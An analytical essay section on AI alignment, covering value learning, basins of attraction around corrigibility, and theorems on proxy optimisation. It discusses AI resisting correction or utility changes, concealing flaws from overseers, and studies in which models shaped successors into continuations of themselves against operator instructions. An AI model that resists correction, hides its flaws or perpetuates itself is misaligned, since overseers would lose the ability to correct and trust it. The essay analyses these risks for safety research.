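Arbital considers coherent extrapolated volition far too difficult for a first advanced AI. Even the meaning of phrases such as "know more" depends on values, so the AI would probably have to learn what they mean before it could begin extrapolating. Arbital recommends building an AI for a limited task first, and suggests that people could agree in advance to attempt extrapolation later.

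### The case against preferences

Another objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn, even when they are stable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A preference only ranks one option above another, so a learner that doesn't know the reasons for the ranking has little basis for predicting what the person would endorse in a new situation. Concepts like honesty and helpfulness supply those reasons, and applying them takes more than spotting a feature in the data. Judging whether an act was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do.

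*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% relied on maximising utility. It also classed 53% as treating values as static, but two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only 51% of the time, so that figure is unreliable. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, a method that maximises a learned reward by design. The survey is good evidence that this branch of research seldom defines values, but it doesn't establish that a value learner has to make the same mistake.

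The best defense of value learning is that it can use preferences as evidence without treating them as the target. The learner in the bus example already does this, since it uses the overseer's walks only to estimate what she cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself describes people's reported preferences as information about what they care about. It accepts learned rewards in narrow settings such as buying groceries, but says that a more ambitious system would have to learn the values that generate preferences. On this point, the objection changes what the system should learn but not its design, though the learner will need a much richer model of how people reason.

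The reply also covers cases where a person's preferences change because she learns new facts or discovers what she enjoys, since the value learner can aim for what she would want with better information. It doesn't cover someone who deliberately takes up a new way of life, or who comes to accept an oppressive situation because she sees no way out. Her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so the learner must again choose between her earlier and later selves.

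*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should instead meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, who would not assume that it knew a person's values and would let them develop without manipulating them. The AI would also have a reason to accept correction that did not depend on its estimate of those values. But it would have to learn the standards from human judgements, which also contain mistakes. The proposal is also much less ambitious than the original goal, because a good assistant does not try to optimise someone's life.

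The most damaging part of the critique is that people can't rank some options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at serious risk of poverty, and moving to a secure country with no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good, since a slightly higher income in the second country wouldn't decide it for her. A utility function has to give one option a higher score or give both the same score. An AI that maximised that function could steer her towards the option that scored higher before she had formed any preference between them.

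Averaging over several utility functions would not help, because it handles uncertainty about a ranking, and here there may be no ranking. If rankings are often missing for the choices that matter most, ambitious value learning fails in its strict form, which requires a single utility function for everything people care about. A weaker version could keep several utility functions and act only when all of them favour acting. Like the rule that no possible self may be worse off, this would often prevent the AI from acting at all.

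## Whether a nearly right learner moves towards human values

Even if people have values that a learner could aim for, its designers can at best give it a nearly correct model of those values. The remaining errors may shrink, persist or grow as the learner gathers evidence, revises itself and helps to build its successors.

### Basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up at the same place. For example, a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside the rim, but not from outside it. If correct values lay at the bottom of a wide basin, designers would only have to get an AI close to them.

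A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how such a basin could arise. Let $e$ be the error in a learner's picture of human values. The learner uses the same picture to judge what would count as an improvement, so its corrections are as faulty as its values. Suppose that one round of correction changes the error from $e$ to

$$\frac{e^2}{0.5}$$

| Error at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
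|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 2.15 |

If the learner's error starts at 0.4, the first round of correction reduces it by a fifth, and the more accurate model makes the next correction more effective. If the error starts at 0.6, the first round increases it by a fifth, and the learner gets worse at an increasing rate even though it is trying to improve.

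The result depends on the rule for how the error changes. If people could halve the error in every round regardless of the learner's current model of human values, an error of 0.6 would fall to 0.3 and then to 0.15, and every starting point would be inside the basin. If the learner had no tendency to correct itself, an error of 0.4 would stay at 0.4. Researchers disagree about which case applies to which kind of AI.

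### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) made an influential case for a basin. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, modify it or shut it down. In Christiano's broader sense, a corrigible AI also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control.

His argument is about what AI systems do when they build other AI systems. An agent generally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of the overseer's values, it will tend to pass the distortion on, and later systems may add their own. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even without knowing exactly what those are, it can know that she would want its picture of them to become more accurate. A corrigible agent that starts with a slightly wrong picture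 therefore moves towards the right one.

Suppose an AI wrongly believes that the overseer who travels by bus or on foot cares only about time. If the AI has adopted saving time as its own goal, it will build a route planner that saves time, and it will have no reason to make the planner's goal revisable. A corrigible AI will instead build a planner that keeps checking with her, because she would want those checks regardless of what she cares about.

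Christiano compares the usual view of alignment to walking on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own view to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He argues that when AI systems are combined into a more powerful one, its values may drift, but it will try to correct the drift unless it has already lost its corrigibility. He acknowledges that some small changes to an AI would still take it out of the ravine, and that his argument is informal.

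Christiano's proposed AI serves the overseer's short-term preferences, which include her preference that it be corrigible. It switches off when she presses the off button because she wants it to. Christiano thinks an AI can predict this without an accurate model of her values, just as it can predict that she doesn't want to be lied to. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this prediction may seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that predicting whether a plan will mislead someone is easier than devising the plan.

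By contrast, an AI that learns her long-term values and cooperates only because cooperation serves them could become her adversary if its estimate of those values were slightly wrong. This danger underlies the problem of fully updated deference, and Christiano says it can arise in assistance games too, because the learner's model of people will inevitably be misspecified.

An ambitious value learner's fixed goal is to serve whatever people value, so, like Christiano's corrigible agent, it has a reason to improve its estimate of those values and to build successors that keep learning. But it uses its own prior and model of human mistakes to judge what counts as an improvement, and it has no similar reason to let anyone change that prior or model.

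### Errors in the overseer's own values

Wei Dai had found Christiano's argument persuasive, but in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) he pointed out a gap in it. The overseer and her corrigible AI together form a system that pursues her current values, which may be a distorted version of what she really values. Dai notes that this assumes people can be wrong about their own values.

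She may give too much weight to the religion or ideology of her time. Her metapreferences may also be bad if, for example, she avoids arguments against her moral beliefs, admires certainty or chooses advisers who agree with her. She may also be careless in unfamiliar situations, such as reading messages that an AI has optimised to persuade her.

A corrigible AI would learn all of this accurately and help her act on it. Christiano's case for safety therefore seems to depend on a second basin, around human values, that would draw her mistaken values towards the correct ones. But if such a basin exists, it could also help an ambitious value learner that starts out nearly right, and corrigible AI would lose some of its advantage.

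One reader defended Christiano by comparing two chains of AI systems. If each system copies its goals from the one before, an error in one reaches all its successors. In a corrigible chain, every system looks to the same overseer, and the reader thought it would be very strange if they all made the same mistakes about her. The reader added that a powerful AI should be able to tell her deeper values from her superficial ones.

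This is a good answer to the worry about copying errors. But systems that shared a mistake model could easily make the same mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour alone doesn't reveal which of her values are deeper. The reader also accepted that the defence would fail if the AI systems nudged her into different preferences along the way.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, guessed that there is a broad basin around human values if people are careful enough, but that it is very thin in some directions. In the illustration, each kind of error would then have its own threshold instead of 0.5. An error of 0.4 shrinks if the threshold is 0.5, but grows to 1.6 in a single round if the threshold is 0.1.

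Demski thinks being careful could mean building an AI that works out values roughly as people do. It would look for mistakes in its reasoning, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. If it started close enough to the human way of thinking, it might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Demski finds this plausible because it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular values, and because experience shows which principles work. Such a value learner would be much like a corrigible AI, except that it would defer to what people would conclude after doing more philosophy.

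Dai doubted that people would be so careful. By his generous estimate in 2022, the equivalent of three full-time researchers were studying metapreferences or the nature of philosophical reasoning in relation to AI risk.

A learner can't reduce an error that its designers have hard-coded. One participant imagined an AI that serves whatever humans want, but with a hard-coded definition of "human". If aliens created a trillion psychopaths who met the definition, the AI would have to serve them too. It might understand that its designers would never have wanted this, but it couldn't change the definition.

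### Which design locks in mistakes

One of Dai's readers argued that distorted values are a lasting catastrophe only if they become permanent, or "locked in". A corrigible AI keeps change possible, whereas an ambitious value learner may make its best guess permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that lock-in is the default, because an AI that optimises its present values will resist any change to them. Yet people's understanding of their own needs has changed repeatedly with science and economic growth.

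Dai thought that a corrigible AI also carried a very high risk of lock-in, because its overseer could have bad metapreferences. A value learner might even be safer in this respect, because people could examine the metapreferences it had learned and intervene if they were unsafe.

That advantage depends on whether people can read what the AI has learned before it acts, and on who reads it. An overseer who likes agreeable advisers may see nothing wrong with an AI that has learned to provide them. A corrigible AI would at least let her correct the problem later if she came to regret it. Any mistakes that get locked in are therefore more likely to be the AI's own with a value learner and the overseer's with a corrigible AI.

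### Dearnaley's three requirements

Roger Dearnaley makes a stronger claim than Christiano in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024). Value learning has a basin of attraction because its designers intend it to converge on human values. He argues that any sufficiently capable AI that starts close enough to human values will converge too, even if nobody designed it as a value learner, because it can work out that it should become one.

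To move towards human values, the learner has to understand that fallible people built it and that they would want its goals to match theirs. It also has to accept that any mismatch is a design flaw, and put their wishes before its own. Dearnaley states these points in only 231 words, and compares omitting them to leaving the wings or engines out of an aircraft's design.

He later set out three requirements for convergence:

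- The AI must be willing to change its utility function, and must remain willing after each change.
- It must aim the changes at what people want. It therefore has to understand that people want this, and it has to care.
- Repeated changes must add up to progress, and none of them may take the AI out of the basin.

To move towards human values, a nearly right learner must be willing to change its utility function, which conflicts with the usual account of how an agent with a utility function behaves. Suppose the AI's current function, $U$, rates future A at 10 and future B at 3, and a proposed replacement, $U'$, rates A at 2 and B at 9. The AI will bring about A if it keeps $U$ and B if it switches. Keeping $U$ therefore scores 7 points higher under $U$, and switching scores 7 points higher under $U'$, regardless of which function is closer to human values.

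Dearnaley concludes that the AI would learn nothing by consulting either function. He thinks an intelligent AI would see this, treat the choice as a factual question, and look for evidence of which function comes closer to the decisions its makers would reach if they knew more and reasoned better.

He is right that the result gives no information about human values, but an AI that maximises $U$ doesn't need that information. It would lose 7 points by switching, and being able to predict the loss doesn't make it smaller. Similarly, a mother could predict that she would refuse a drug that would end her love for her child, and she would still have good reason to refuse it. The AI will set $U$ aside only if it already gives weight to what its makers would want.

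Dearnaley accepts that an AI with no interest in what people want is outside the basin. He is particularly concerned about self-interest, which an AI could learn from human writing. A self-interested AI might follow his whole argument, agree that it had been built wrongly and still be content to stay as it is. The edge of the basin lies between this AI and a completely unselfish one, at the point where self-interest and concern for its makers balance exactly. This point is like the error of 0.5 in the illustration. Dearnaley can't say where it is, but he argues that an AI with only a trace of self-interest would let people remove that trace.

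His argument that an AI should care rests on the idea that a constructed thing gets its purpose from the people who make it, much as a living thing gets its purpose from evolution. But an AI could know its purpose and be indifferent to it, as Soares's example of contraception illustrates, so the argument can only affect an AI that already cares about people.

Dearnaley asked GPT-4 whether people would want an AI with the wrong goals to correct those goals. GPT-4 answered that people would regard the difference as a significant problem, and Dearnaley took this as a sign that it was already inside the basin. After further questions, he concluded that it was close but perhaps not quite inside. These answers are evidence of what GPT-4 had learned, but much weaker evidence of what it would do.

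*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that can recognise their own faults and still act on them. Extra training on a narrow task had made the models harmful in many other ways. Models trained on trivia questions scored an average of 0.92 for choosing harmful options, compared with 0.19 for those trained on computer code. They also described themselves as more harmful, scoring 0.62 against 0.36.

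The requirement of steady progress would be hard to meet even for an AI that cared. Dearnaley describes the task as a large research project in AI engineering and the human sciences. It would require deciding whose preferences count and how to combine them, as well as a good theory of human mistakes. He expects an AI to find most of that theory in existing writing about people, but says confusion about mistakes is one of the likelier ways for the project to fail. The writing can help only if the AI assumes that people are mostly right about which of their actions were mistakes. The project could also go wrong if an update produced an AI that no longer saw a need for further updates, so Dearnaley wants each new version to understand and accept the whole argument.

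Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people should rely on this kind of process. If they hand all alignment research to an AI, building that AI is their last piece of alignment work, and the AI they start with is either aligned or not. A supporter of the basin argument could reply that "aligned" need only mean "inside the basin", which is an easier target. But people would still have to know where the basin's edge was, and nobody would be there to help if they had misjudged it.

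Conitzer also considers an AI that people try to keep guiding. If it came to think in terms they couldn't follow, asking for their views might be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The AI might still want to be corrected, but people would no longer be able to correct it.

### Several end points and gradual drift

Even if the process always reaches a stable result, there could be more than one such result. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post pointed out that people correct the AI, the AI helps build the society that forms the next generation, and that generation makes the next corrections. Fashions change people's opinions too. Over several generations, it would be very surprising if only one stable result were possible. A result is stable if the people living at the time see nothing to correct, but earlier generations might have been horrified by it.

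The process could reach such a result through steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose people accept any change that moves their current values by at most 0.05. Twenty changes could move their values by 1.0, which they might have rejected if anyone had proposed it at the start. A corrigible AI would have no reason to object, because it had permission for every step.

Later generations who disagree with us could be wiser than we are, or damaged. The participant's example of damage is a population perfectly satisfied because they have electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He suggested asking people slightly more intelligent than either generation, with the memories of both, to judge between them. If the process reached a fork, the AI could also favour the path on which people remained able to survive without advanced technology. That would rule out the population with electrodes,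 but not a cruel society whose members were healthy and capable.

Another participant doubted that "true values" means anything apart from what people would converge on if they reflected in the way they most endorse. On this view, a person has true values only if there is a basin. To gather evidence, this participant proposed surveying people, taking them on retreats for moral reflection and checking whether their earlier answers predicted the views they ended up with. Others expected convergence, but nobody in the discussion had data.

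### Whether an AI can monitor itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questions whether an AI that starts out corrigible would stay that way. Training reliably improves whatever it measures, so if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, they could keep an AI corrigible through any number of changes. Nobody can measure it that well, because a corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons.

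The basin argument therefore depends on the AI monitoring itself. The AI has to understand corrigibility, want to be corrigible and correct itself whenever it drifts. But an AI changes whenever it learns something or reflects on its goals. It could fail to notice some of these changes, and others could weaken its monitoring, its desire to be corrigible or its understanding of corrigibility.

Byrnes gives an example in which an AI wants to do whatever its supervisor wants. It learns from a psychology textbook how much she loves her best friend, and because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. It then considers what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt her friend, and decides to make an exception for that case, which will probably never arise. From then on, the AI is no longer corrigible and doesn't want to become corrigible again.

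In the same discussion, Rohin Shah disagreed with Byrnes, who had argued that an AI with millions of adjustable parts has millions of ways to drift. Shah answered that one argument can cover them all, since an intelligent AI that wants to stay corrigible won't choose any change it expects to make it less corrigible. He also thought this risk wasn't specific to corrigibility, because an AI that wanted to make money could also change itself by mistake into one that worked for free.

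Byrnes agreed that the problem was general. He worried that an AI might become capable enough to be dangerous before it became capable enough to keep its goals stable. One of his suggestions was a monitor that never changes, such as a stored earlier version of the AI with the power to reverse later changes.

They also disagreed about what counts as close. Shah's intuition was that an AI with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach 100%. Byrnes imagined an AI that does everything its supervisor wants, except when that would drive Amazonian frogs extinct. The exception would almost never matter, so the AI might seem more than 99.9% corrigible. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because without it the AI might one day let the frogs die out. So we can't tell whether an AI is inside the basin from the share of situations in which it behaves correctly,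 and a much less obedient AI could be inside if it welcomed correction.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

The frog example also helps to explain "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), the approach of Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI. *0. CAST* (2024) argues that developers should train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other fundamental goal.

Harms pictures possible goals as a landscape and training as throwing a marble onto it without exact aim. Most of the landscape is flat, so an AI that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples will keep both goals, even if it only ever makes paperclips. The ground slopes only where an AI has preferences about its own goals. Harms expects the area around human values to be flat too, because people with unusual preferences more often defend them than try to get rid of them. On this view, Dai's second basin probably doesn't exist, and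 an ambitious value learner that lands slightly off target will stay there.

Corrigibility is different, according to Harms, because it is simple enough for training to get fairly close to it, and because a mostly corrigible AI will let people correct its remaining flaws. Adding other goals would undermine this, because an AI that learned a slightly wrong version of ethics alongside corrigibility might resist correction on ethical grounds.

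For a similar reason, Harms disagrees with Christiano's view that corrigibility will emerge from an AI's attempt to satisfy people's preferences. Suppose the AI gives happiness too much weight in its model of what people want. If it reports the flaw, people will correct it, and by its mistaken standard they will then be worse off. Its aim of satisfying them therefore gives it a reason not to report the flaw.

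An AI built this way would leave ethics to the people in charge. Harms believes that if they told it to make a biological weapon, it should check repeatedly that they understood the consequences and then obey. The design therefore gives no protection against the distorted values that concern Dai. Harms says it should be used only if the people in charge are wise, benevolent and hard to corrupt, and suggests a small group chosen by several governments.

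Harms also takes seriously an argument from Yudkowsky that training may push AI systems away from corrigibility. As an AI becomes more competent, it learns to protect itself from interference, because interference usually gets in the way of its tasks. Small departures from corrigibility might then grow during training instead of shrinking. In 2024, Harms knew of no published experiment that demonstrated this effect.

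A year later, Harms still favoured the approach but withdrew parts of the argument for it. One problem was a formula meant to measure how much power an AI gives to the people it serves. The formula subtracted the value of one imagined scenario from that of another, so an AI could raise its score by making the subtracted scenario as bad as possible. That scenario was the one most like real use, in which people's instructions match their values, so an AI that maximised the formula would have had a reason to ruin the world.

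Jeremy Gillen, another researcher, convinced Harms that the picture of a basin was misleading too. Two AI systems can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently. The next improvement to a nearly corrigible AI may require a new architecture, and a change that large could move it out of the basin. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Gillen is sceptical that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt.

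Harms also became more pessimistic about finding flaws by testing. An engineer who stops an engine from making a grinding noise can drive the car to check whether she has fixed the fault. The developers of a very powerful AI may not be able to run an equivalent test safely. Even after removing every warning sign they know how to look for, they won't know whether the AI is corrigible or only appears to be.

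### Experiments with language models

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, call the basin claim the "corrigibility attractor hypothesis" and propose ways to test it. Researchers would train models of increasing size only to be corrigible, then check whether the models still put new instructions ahead of conflicting older ones and whether their corrigibility survived further training. The paper reports no results. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the approach in practice.

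Two studies from late 2026 test related ideas. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines what models do when they can influence the training of their successors. In one scenario, the successor's objective was fixed, and the model could choose only how much of the training data expressed each of several views of what the successor is. When a model increased the share of one view, it chose its own view between 74% and 99% of the time. About half the time, models also used their influence to make the successor a continuation of themselves, against the operator's instructions.

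These results support Christiano's premise that agents tend to pass on what they have. They also give reason for caution about his conclusion, because a corrigible AI would have followed the operator's instructions about its successor. However, the models passed on a view of themselves, and the study doesn't establish that they would also pass on a mistaken view of human values.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It wrote a new version, tested it in conversations and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Across 54 runs, all the models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values lasted through more than 100 revisions in the longest run.

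The models were much worse at judging whether they had improved. For five of them, Stroganov compared answers produced with the old and new prompts in runs where the task was to become "better". The same model, using its old prompt, judged the answers without being told which prompt had produced each one. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

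| Model | Runs it declared finished | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

By its own earlier standard, GPT-5.1's revisions made it worse more than twice as often as they made it better, and it didn't detect the decline. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and its answers became wordier and less concrete. GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt with no detectable effect on its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 made most of its gains in its first revision and stopped revising soon after. None of the models accounted for the possibility that a good result in a test conversation was luck.

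This is the weakness in self-monitoring that Byrnes described, although here it appeared in ordinary helpfulness rather than corrigibility. The values in the prompts were stable, but they were already close to what developers train such models to express. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model would have corrected a wrong value or preserved it too. Stroganov also tracked the values only in the text of the prompts, and the prompt was the only part of themselves that the models could change.

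## How much harm a remaining error can do

Even a learner that tends to correct itself may stop before its model of human values is fully correct. It would then optimise a proxy, a utility function that resembles what people value but doesn't match it. The damage depends on the kind of error and on how hard the learner optimises.

### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known pessimistic answer in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals. In his view, human value has many parts, and in some cases losing a single part would make the rest worthless.

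One of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A mind that valued everything humans value except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he wasn't sure this was possible.

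Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily develop boredom, because the exploration it prompts is useful only up to a point. Most possible utility maximisers would explore for a while and then repeat the best option they had found. A system built without boredom would not add it later either, because none of its existing values would give it a reason to.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with this conclusion in the comments and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky answered that people judge the result lucky by the values evolution happened to give them. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson responded to a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his paraphrase, one of the book's core arguments is that knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances.

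Another of Yudkowsky's readers thought that an imprecise utility function would lead to a dull universe only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all others. A further objection was that only processes can be fragile. For example, people often fail to write down a 12-digit phone number from memory in one go, but they usually succeed if they write it digit by digit while someone points out mistakes. On this view, a slightly wrong utility function is most dangerous when nobody can correct it.

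### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models one version of the worry mathematically. In the model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot optimises a proxy that counts only some of these attributes.

One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

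Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. The table shows one path the system could take.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Proxy utility rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further to gain a little more of something in the proxy.

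How bad this is depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). True utility is happiness, $x$, plus beauty, $y$, and resources limit them so that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The world starts with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, for a utility of 6, and the proxy counts only happiness. Neth sets the lowest possible beauty at 0. The other rows of the table show what would happen if beauty could fall below 0.

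| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the end | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −1,000 | 4.32 | −995.7 |

In the last row, the robot gives up a further 1,000 units of beauty to gain less than 0.1 of happiness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or pushes utility below any given level. This usually holds when increasing an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the loss is unlimited no matter which attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one, and no matter how the robot searches.

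Neth argues that these conditions don't identify when proxies fail. If the world in the example starts with 2 of each attribute and beauty can't go below 0, optimising the proxy raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The conditions also exclude any utility function with a lower limit, but even with such a function, optimising a proxy can lead to a much worse result than people could have had.

Neth proposes a different condition, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The world that starts with 3 of each attribute meets the condition, but the world that starts with 2 of each doesn't. Like the original theorem, this result covers only the long run and doesn't show how soon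 the harm begins.

Neth's broader criticism is that a proxy can be wrong in ways other than leaving something out. It might count everything people care about but weight it wrongly, or it might measure something that only tends to accompany what they value. An ambitious value learner could easily get the weights wrong, since it has to infer how people trade one good thing against another.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

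Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the other attributes correctly given those levels. But designers would have to protect attributes that they couldn't list.

People could instead keep updating the proxy. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before anyone could react. The best guarantee then comes from switching the robot off at once, which produces no benefit.

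The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to increase its proxy. People can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement add about twice as much value as diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is a good one. Once all four attributes reach 5, pursuing the proxy adds no more value, and people must change it or stop the robot.

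Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best possible state when both methods are used together. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most and the least value, and the robot holds everything else constant. The robot also has to let people change the proxy, which a learner that has stopped deferring to its overseer wouldn't do.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, whereas this method requires them to know how much every attribute contributes. Neth suggests "chill optimization" as a less demanding alternative, in which people let an AI optimise their best proxy, stop it when things start getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy. They only have to know whether life is improving, but this can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or something else affects the result. They also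 give up any guarantee of reaching the best state, or even of improving on the present one.

### Proxies that pass a check

Designers might hope to catch a bad proxy before they deploy the AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes that designers can guarantee that the AI's utility function differs from human values in at most a fraction $\beta$ of all possible states of the world. No real designer can guarantee this. The paper treats human values as a utility function too, and both functions give each state a number from 0, for the worst imaginable, to 1, for the best.

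Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a rule that takes a utility function $g$, a starting probability $p$ for each state, and a number $k$ for its power. It returns new probabilities, subject to these requirements:

- At zero power, the probabilities stay the same.
- The expected value of $g$ never falls as power increases.
- As power grows without limit, the probability of ending up in a state that $g$ rates close to the maximum approaches one, and the expected value of $g$ approaches that maximum.

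A proxy is catastrophic if every such optimiser, from every starting point that gives all states some chance, eventually drives expected human value to its lowest possible level. One example of an optimiser is the Boltzmann optimiser, which gives a state $x$ the probability

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

This is the noisily rational formula with starting probabilities added, and with $k$ in place of $\beta$.

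In the paper's railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. If either train turns, it wastes time, and if both turn, they crash.

| Result | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI is right about three of the four results, so it passes any check that allows errors in a quarter of them. If all four results start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimiser has these effects:

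| Power | Probability of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the AI had the right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

Increasing power from 10 to 50 slightly improves the result for an AI with the right values but makes a crash almost certain for this one.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a check that allows even one wrong state will let some catastrophic proxy pass. For example, a junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and the AI could be right about all but one of them and still have a catastrophic proxy.

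The result is less severe if people do consider some states perfect. Suppose a junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, and people would be completely satisfied with 100 of them. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about at least 101 settings, because it has to mark down all 100 perfect ones and rate a terrible one highly. (The theorem assumes that people give at least three different ratings.) But this minimum applies only to proxies that are disastrous under every optimiser. If the AI rated the 100 perfect settings correctly but also rated one crash as perfect, a very powerful Boltzmann optimiser that started with equal probabilities would cause the crash about 1% of the time.

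Real worlds vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider a check that tolerates small differences everywhere and large ones in a small share of states. They prove that some catastrophic proxy always passes, however strict the check. The proof adds a very thin spike to the true utility function at the state people consider worst. The spike covers so few states that the check allows it, but a powerful enough optimiser will end up there.

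Such an error could also stay hidden until the AI became powerful, in which case tests at low power would give little warning. As a simplified example, suppose an AI rates a disaster at 1 and everything else at 0.9, and the disaster makes up one ten-thousandth of all states. If all states start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimiser brings about the disaster 1.5% of the time at a power of 50, half the time at 92 and 99.7% of the time at 150.

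The paper's last model addresses Neth's point about weights. The AI cares about everything that people care about and wants more of each, but it may trade one attribute against another differently. It will therefore end up at a point where no attribute can increase without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind leads to each such point, however little people value it. A restaurant AI that cares about the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction completely.

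The size of the loss depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. Suppose people value two attributes at $2a + b$, and the AI maximises $a + 2b$. If $a$ and $b$ can add up to at most 10, the AI chooses only $b$, and people get half of the best possible value. If instead their squares can add up to at most 100, the AI chooses some of each, and people get 80%. Errors of this kind can lead to the worst possible outcome for people only if the set of possible worlds has an unusual shape.

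### Whether such errors are likely

These theorems show that dangerous proxies exist, which is a much weaker result than showing that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each utility function. They suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

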